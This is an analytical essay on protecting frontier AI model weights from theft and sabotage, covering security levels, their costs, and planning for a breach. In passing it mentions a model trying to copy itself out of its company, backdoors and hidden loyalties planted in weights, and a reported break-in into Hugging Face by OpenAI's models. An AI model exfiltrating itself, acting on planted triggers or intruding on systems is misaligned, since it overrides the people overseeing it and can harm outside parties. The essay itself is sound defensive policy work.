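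Cloud providers are a more direct risk, because the weights are on their machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose employees maintain the servers. The AI companies didn't hire these employees and can't easily monitor them, and confidential computing doesn't yet fully prevent them from accessing the weights.

Each additional company that hosts a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them. Suppose three providers hold the weights, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft within three years is 17 per cent. The big cloud companies have larger security teams than any AI start-up, so moving weights to them may still be safer than keeping them in-house. Smaller hosts are more worrying. OpenAI now wants governments to require companies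 that host and run AI models to secure their systems.

Google owns its data centres and designs many of its own chips, so it depends less on outside hosts. Since 2025, though, it has offered Gemini models on hardware in customers' buildings, for organisations that can't send their data to a public cloud. Google relies on confidential computing to protect these copies. But a customer, or a spy who works for one, could have physical access to the machine for years, and chip suppliers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

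Outside evaluators test models before release, often with the safeguards switched off to learn what the model can do without them. They normally connect to the developer's servers and don't receive the weights, so a thief who broke into an evaluator could use an unusually dangerous model, but only until the developer noticed and cut off access.

For Astra, OpenAI said it would give outside testers "recommended security controls" for the riskiest work. A recommendation is weaker than a condition of access, and outside testers range from government institutes with experience of classified work to small non-profits. OpenAI could refuse to work with a tester that ignored its advice, but it hasn't said publicly that it would.

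More outside checking carries a security risk. To judge whether a company can protect its weights, an expert needs to know where they are, who can reach them and how the defences work. A foreign intelligence service would want the same information. Companies can limit the risk by having reviewers work on site, on the company's own computers, and by publishing only the reviewers' conclusions. There would be few reviewers compared with the hundreds of employees who already know such details.

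## What level of protection should companies aim for?

How much a company should spend on preventing theft depends on the consequences and on whether better security would work, as well as on how likely theft is. A company could reasonably do very little about a near-certain theft if the thief would gain almost nothing or if better security wouldn't stop the thief. Enormous spending could be justified if a theft would be disastrous, even if it is unlikely.

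The argument that companies should aim for SL5 because a state will probably steal a frontier model also assumes that the loss would be grave, that SL5 would make theft much less likely, that the cost would be acceptable, and that companies would reach SL5 before they need it. These assumptions are fairly convincing for a few models but weak for most others.

### How bad would a theft be?

In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish expected that states had already stolen model weights and other important secrets, but didn't consider this a catastrophe, because the models at the time weren't dangerous enough.

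The harm from a stolen model depends on what it can do and who gets it. Ladish's research group spent only a few hundred dollars removing the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model, so a government could easily do the same to a stolen one. Customers, reputation and the law also constrain companies. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that thieves face none of these constraints.

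The thief may also be unusually reckless. Ladish notes that companies' plans for controlling very capable models rely on a patient developer, and a government desperate enough to steal a model may not be patient. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a US company builds a model that can do AI research, decides that its safeguards aren't ready and pauses to work on them. A foreign government steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. It then either loses control of them or uses them to attack other countries, so the US company's pause doesn't prevent the harm.

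*AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. "Years" is too long for an ordinary model, since free models are only months behind the leading ones. The estimate is more believable for a model that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to keep up afterwards.

Theft by one government is probably less dangerous than a public leak, since the states most able to steal a model don't want terrorists to have it either. But that government would then have to guard its copy too, and the original developer couldn't control how well it did so.

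The theft of a frontier model would be grave if the model gave real help with weapons of mass destruction, was far better at hacking than anything freely available, or did much of the work of AI researchers. The theft of a general chatbot that had been on sale for six months would mostly harm the company.

### How much would more protection lower the risk?

The value of better security depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft, not on how high that chance is to begin with. If p₀ is the chance of theft with current security, p₁ the chance with better security, L the loss from a theft and C the cost of the improvement, the improvement is worthwhile when (p₀ − p₁)L > C.

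Suppose the chance that a state steals a company's best model by 2030 is 60 per cent at SL3, 35 per cent at SL4 and 10 per cent at SL5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each step up would then cut the chance of theft by 25 percentage points, so each would be worth up to a quarter of the loss from a theft. The step from SL3 to SL4 would almost certainly cost less than the step from SL4 to SL5.

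The last step, from SL4 to SL5, could easily reduce the risk by less than 25 percentage points. If a competitor has an equally good model at SL4, with its own independent 35 per cent chance of theft, the thief has two chances to steal one. Moving one company to SL5 then lowers the chance that the thief gets at least one of the models from 58 per cent to about 42, a drop of 16 points instead of 25.

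#### When the company bears only part of the loss

Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may not suffer at all if the public never learns of a theft.

Suppose the total loss would be $200 billion, so each step is worth up to $50 billion to the world. Suppose also that moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $4 billion and from SL4 to SL5 another $15 billion. These numbers are illustrative too.

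| Share of the loss the company bears | Value of each step to the company | Pay $4 billion for SL4? | Pay another $15 billion for SL5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | No | No |

In this example, SL4 pays for itself only if the company bears at least 8 per cent of the loss, and SL5 only if it bears at least 30 per cent. Ladish reached a similar conclusion without numbers, expecting that companies' own incentives would lead them to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

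The right level of protection can depend on whose interests count. A company that considers only its own finances might rationally stop at SL4 even when the rest of the world would gladly pay for SL5, so SL5 could still be the right target.

### What strict security costs

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but says the estimate isn't well calibrated. Brundage thinks the money matters less than the delay. A company with a lead of only a few months couldn't accept a measure that halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers so much that they all joined a competitor.

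Anthropic (2026) has started to measure how much extreme security would reduce its productivity. According to updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, it built a prototype of its main workflows under such security and ran real work in it. It hasn't published the result in the roadmap, and this is probably the most important missing number in the debate.

#### Slower safety research

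Strict security also slows AI safety research. Much of that research involves probing the most capable model available, retraining it in different ways and watching how it responds. Researchers who need approval for each experiment will run fewer experiments.

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to understand what it is doing, could suffer most. It needs direct access to the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues would confine it to the enclaves that hold the weights, where only tested and signed code may run. Its results can also be large and revealing, and therefore hard to export under a cap on outgoing data.

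Security also has some benefits for safety. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

#### Less outside scrutiny

Wasil and colleagues want the US government to interview employees of AI companies regularly, station auditors inside the companies and staff a hotline for people who see something dangerous. Strict secrecy makes all three harder. If only a few dozen people know what a model can do, fewer people can warn anyone about it, and the company can more easily work out who did.

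Bringing the scrutiny inside the secure area would help. Anthropic says it recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and that it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. Such evaluators would need vetting like everyone else, and the company might choose its own critics, but this would still be much better than having no independent evaluators.

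#### More power in fewer hands

A model that could replace a company's researchers would give great power to whoever controlled it. Giving fewer people access makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice or stop abuse by those who still have access.

For models that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers restrict and monitor even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Applying these controls to the company's leaders spreads power, which would become concentrated if security instead protected the leaders from everyone else.

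Government control wouldn't remove the problem. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a national project in which the US races to build advanced AI and dominate its development. They rate the risk of harmful lock-in as high, giving a lasting authoritarian regime as an example.

#### A stronger reason to race

The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the objection that better security might make countries race harder to build powerful AI, because the winner could keep its lead. Winning is worth less if rivals can steal the winner's model. The post presents this as a possible side effect, not as a reason to think that security does more harm than good.

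The opposite effect is at least as plausible. A company can give up some of its lead to do safety work if it expects its model to stay secret, but not if it expects a theft next month. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leading company would use the time for safety work.

### Could companies get there in time?

The SL5 Task Force hopes to have companies ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but the models that most require that protection may come sooner. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

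In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed programmes within about two years except by pausing AI development or doing something with a similar effect, such as deploying models only in very limited settings. Karnofsky led the redesign of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president, so he is not a neutral source. But his view is consistent with what RAND and the SL5 Task Force say about how long such protection takes to build.

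Anthropic's trials have been slightly more encouraging. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had finished its prototype and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, though it hadn't put comparable effort into physical security.

SL5 loses much of its value if companies reach it late. The table uses the same illustrative chances of theft, spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, and is based on the assumption that each improvement takes effect on 1 January.

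| Path | Chance of theft by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| SL3 throughout | 60% |
| SL3 until 2029, then SL5 | 48% |
| SL3 in 2027, then SL4 | 45% |
| SL3 in 2027, SL4 in 2028, SL5 in 2029 | 38% |

Reaching SL4 a year earlier reduces the chance of theft by 2030 slightly more than waiting at SL3 for SL5. Adding SL5 in 2029 to the SL4 path lowers that chance by about 6 percentage points rather than 25, because two of the three years have already passed. However, the table understates the value of SL5, because its protection would last beyond 2030 and a theft in 2029 would be much worse than one in 2027 if the most dangerous models arrive in 2029.

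### Five positions on the right target

#### SL5 before models become dangerous

This position starts from the fact that nobody can take back a stolen file. Wasil and colleagues conclude that governments have few options once a model's weights have spread, so most of their preparation should go into prevention.

SL4 may also fail when security matters most. In an online comment, Asher Brass points out that if companies only reach SL4, we should expect the most capable states to succeed once they make theft a top priority. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an effort.

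The buildings and chips needed for SL5 take years to develop, so a company that waits for proof of danger will start too late. Nevo therefore proposes a national programme to make SL5 available if it becomes strategically important, without requiring companies to adopt it straight away.

The case for preparing SL5 is much stronger than the case for applying it to every model. A company can't sell a model to the public while keeping it on an isolated network, and for most models the added security doesn't justify giving up those sales. If the dangerous models arrive in 2027, a company aiming for SL5 by 2029 would still need other protections in the meantime.

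#### A target that rises with capability

Most safety frameworks take this approach. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these frameworks as conditional red lines. A company that follows such a framework avoids paying for SL5 when SL3 is enough.

Capability thresholds only work if the company sets them early enough and judges honestly whether it has crossed them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automation. A model that did half of that work would already be a very attractive target. Anthropic accepts that earlier thresholds, with less demanding protections, may be sensible.

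Even the level Anthropic recommends at that point looks too low. It says developers should make a strong case that stealing the weights wouldn't make any user, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4, which isn't meant to stop leading states' top-priority operations.

Karnofsky says such a policy can distort a company's judgement. Under Anthropic's old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track, but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

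The tests often don't give a clear answer either. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models' help with weapons posed little risk. Nine months later, after a well-funded trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky.

Anthropic's new policy removes the automatic penalty by separating what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires the industry-wide level, a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. He seems right about the risk, but Karnofsky would reply that a promise the company can't keep doesn't reduce it either.

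In Anthropic's recommendations, the security target depends on who might steal the model as well as on what the model can do, and countries or companies in a credible shared safety regime wouldn't have to count as threats to each other's weights. A treaty could therefore lower the level of security a company needs. The treaty's members would still have to trust that nobody was stealing secretly, and verifying that would be very hard.

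#### SL3 or SL4 now

A company that can't stop the world's best intelligence service can still stop almost everyone else, which matters if the danger grows with the number of groups that have the model. SL4 would shut out criminals and most routine state operations, and make the remaining attackers spend more time and money.

Many of the improvements are mundane. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its work on extreme security to fix a long list of ordinary weaknesses first, because attackers look for the easiest way in. Karnofsky worries that the company had neglected this "unsexy" side of security because it put so much effort into protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its network.

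Karnofsky also found that staff work harder towards a goal they can reach. The old policy's higher security levels seemed so far off that staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and general improvements, and they felt little of the urgency that had driven the earlier work.

This is the best advice for the next year, but it's incomplete as a plan for 2029. Ordinary improvements won't produce new chips or shielded buildings, so a company that only works on the next achievable step may never start the projects that take four years.

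#### Accepting that the file will be lost

Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomers" for people who think companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. They can point to precedents. Chinese hackers took about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which people with security clearances had listed their debts and relationships. Iran guarded its Natanz uranium plant heavily, but the US and Israel still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

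A frontier model looks even harder to guard, because thousands of machines may be using it at any moment. On this view, companies can't stop a state from stealing a model, so they should spend less on trying and more on limiting the damage from a theft.

Brundage answers that some heavily used secrets stay safe. Nuclear weapons have to be available at short notice, and nobody has stolen one and used it on a city. Billions of people rely daily on a small number of encryption keys that certify websites, yet thieves rarely get them. Model weights have a similar advantage because almost nobody who uses a model needs access to the file.

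The comparison with keys is helpful but too optimistic, because a frontier model is much harder to seal inside a device. Intruders can also do harm without removing a key. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates.

The pessimists may well be right about a popular model that has been running in many data centres for two years, but they're less convincing about an unreleased model that a few hundred people use in one building for three months. Companies can also plan for a theft while still trying to prevent it.

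#### Not building what nobody can protect

The simplest way to keep a state from stealing a dangerous model is not to have one. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and think the world should eventually use it. Their main concern is losing control of AI, but a halt would also give security time to catch up.

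Karnofsky thinks a single company shouldn't commit to pausing. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicts that some competitors would simply be pleased if Anthropic slowed down, and that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to a short delay by the leader. If no competitor has an equivalent model, and the leader waits three months to build better defences, there is nothing equivalent to steal during that time. OpenAI's slowdown over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was a delay of this kind, and the company doesn't seem to have lost its place at the frontier.

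A government-enforced halt would have its own drawbacks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many international versions would concentrate power and centralise AI development. A halt would also leave existing models in place, so it would protect only future ones. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the thief arrived after the company had stopped work.

### Different models need different levels

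The five positions conflict less if a company can set different levels of protection for different assets. Brundage suggests adjusting the balance between security and convenience for each model and reserving the most extreme measures for a few. On the evidence so far, the following targets would be reasonable.

| Model | Sensible target |
|---|---|
| An older model that free ones nearly match | SL3 |
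| The best model on general sale | SL3 now, and SL4 as soon as possible |
| An unreleased model that is much better at hacking or at designing weapons | SL4 before many staff use it |
| A model that can do most of the work of AI researchers | SL5, or a delay and very limited use until SL5 is ready |

A company can meet the last target only if it starts preparing now, before it has such a model. It should also decide in advance who will classify a new model, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result.

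Algorithmic secrets need separate treatment. Brundage suspects that protecting most of them would cost too much because they leak so easily. The measures in this table wouldn't stop a state from learning how a company trains its models.

### Why sabotage matters even if theft doesn't

Some people would tolerate theft, perhaps because they think free models will soon catch up anyway. They should still want strong security, because an intruder who can reach the weights may be able to change them.

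Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). Theft harms only confidentiality, but Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 standard to protect all three. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that defending against backdoors and "secret loyalties" (hidden instructions to serve a particular person or government) is among the most worthwhile work.

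An altered model could do more damage than a stolen one. Every bank, ministry and hospital using an altered model might be relying on it while it writes subtly flawed software or responds to a hidden command, whereas a theft leaves customers with a model that works as intended. If the company also uses the altered model to help train the next one, the next model could inherit the flaw.

Some defences against theft barely help against sabotage. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a saboteur from sending data in, and companies can't yet reliably screen the huge amounts of outside text they need to train a model.

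The goals can also conflict. Backups in several places protect the weights against deletion, but each extra copy is another target for theft. Encrypting the backups and splitting the keys among several people can partly solve this.

To protect integrity, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, and it now digitally signs the text its models process internally. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. These measures wouldn't detect a backdoor that someone had planted during training, because the approved weights would already contain it.

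There is also a strategic argument against very strong security. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Security would need to be good enough to stop terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's work. If companies reached SL5, that balance would probably fail, and a frightened government might consider bombing a data centre that it could no longer hack. Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would be stable and rate its risk of war as high, so it isn't a good reason to leave models exposed, but it does give governments a reason to talk to each other before one country's AI projects become impossible for the others to observe.

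### Preparing for a theft

Planning for a theft reduces the damage rather than the likelihood, so the least secure companies gain the most from it. If good preparation would cut the loss by a fifth, it is worth 12 per cent of the loss to a company with a 60 per cent chance of theft, 7 per cent to one with a 35 per cent chance and 2 per cent to one with a 10 per cent chance. With the illustrative loss of $200 billion, a plan would be worth $14 billion to a company at SL4 (the 35 per cent case), and it might cost a few million dollars to write and practise.

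Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments write plans for specific AI emergencies, agree in advance what would trigger each plan, and hold regular drills. A company could prepare in much the same way.

The company should decide in advance what counts as an alarm. A sign short of proof, such as an unexplained transfer from a machine that holds weights, should be enough to start the plan. The company should also name the people who can cut off access without waiting for a board meeting.

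The company needs contacts in government who can receive secret information at any hour, and some staff with clearance to hear what intelligence agencies know. It should also be ready to warn its cloud providers and competitors, because the thief may be using the same method against them.

Before any theft occurs, the company should store a secure record of the model's weights, and perhaps train the model to respond to a secret trigger phrase, so that it can recognise a stolen copy.

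The company should keep an up-to-date list of each model's most dangerous abilities, so that it knows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. For a hacking model, the list should include the unpatched software flaws it has found, so that software makers can fix the worst ones first. The company could also give defenders early access to the model. Anthropic already plans to identify the most worrying routes to a biological attack with future models and to share ideas for early detection with policymakers.

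The company should check its remaining models, because the intruder may still have access or may have altered something before leaving. It should be able to compare the models' weights with a trusted copy and pause training until that check is complete.

Telling the public about a theft immediately could warn the thief, but delay could leave hospitals and power companies exposed to attacks they might have prepared for. The company and the government should agree on a time limit for disclosure before either has a reason to hide the theft.

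Drills would show whether these measures work under pressure. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face about a break-in by its models, and a state with a stolen hacking model could do a great deal of harm in that time.
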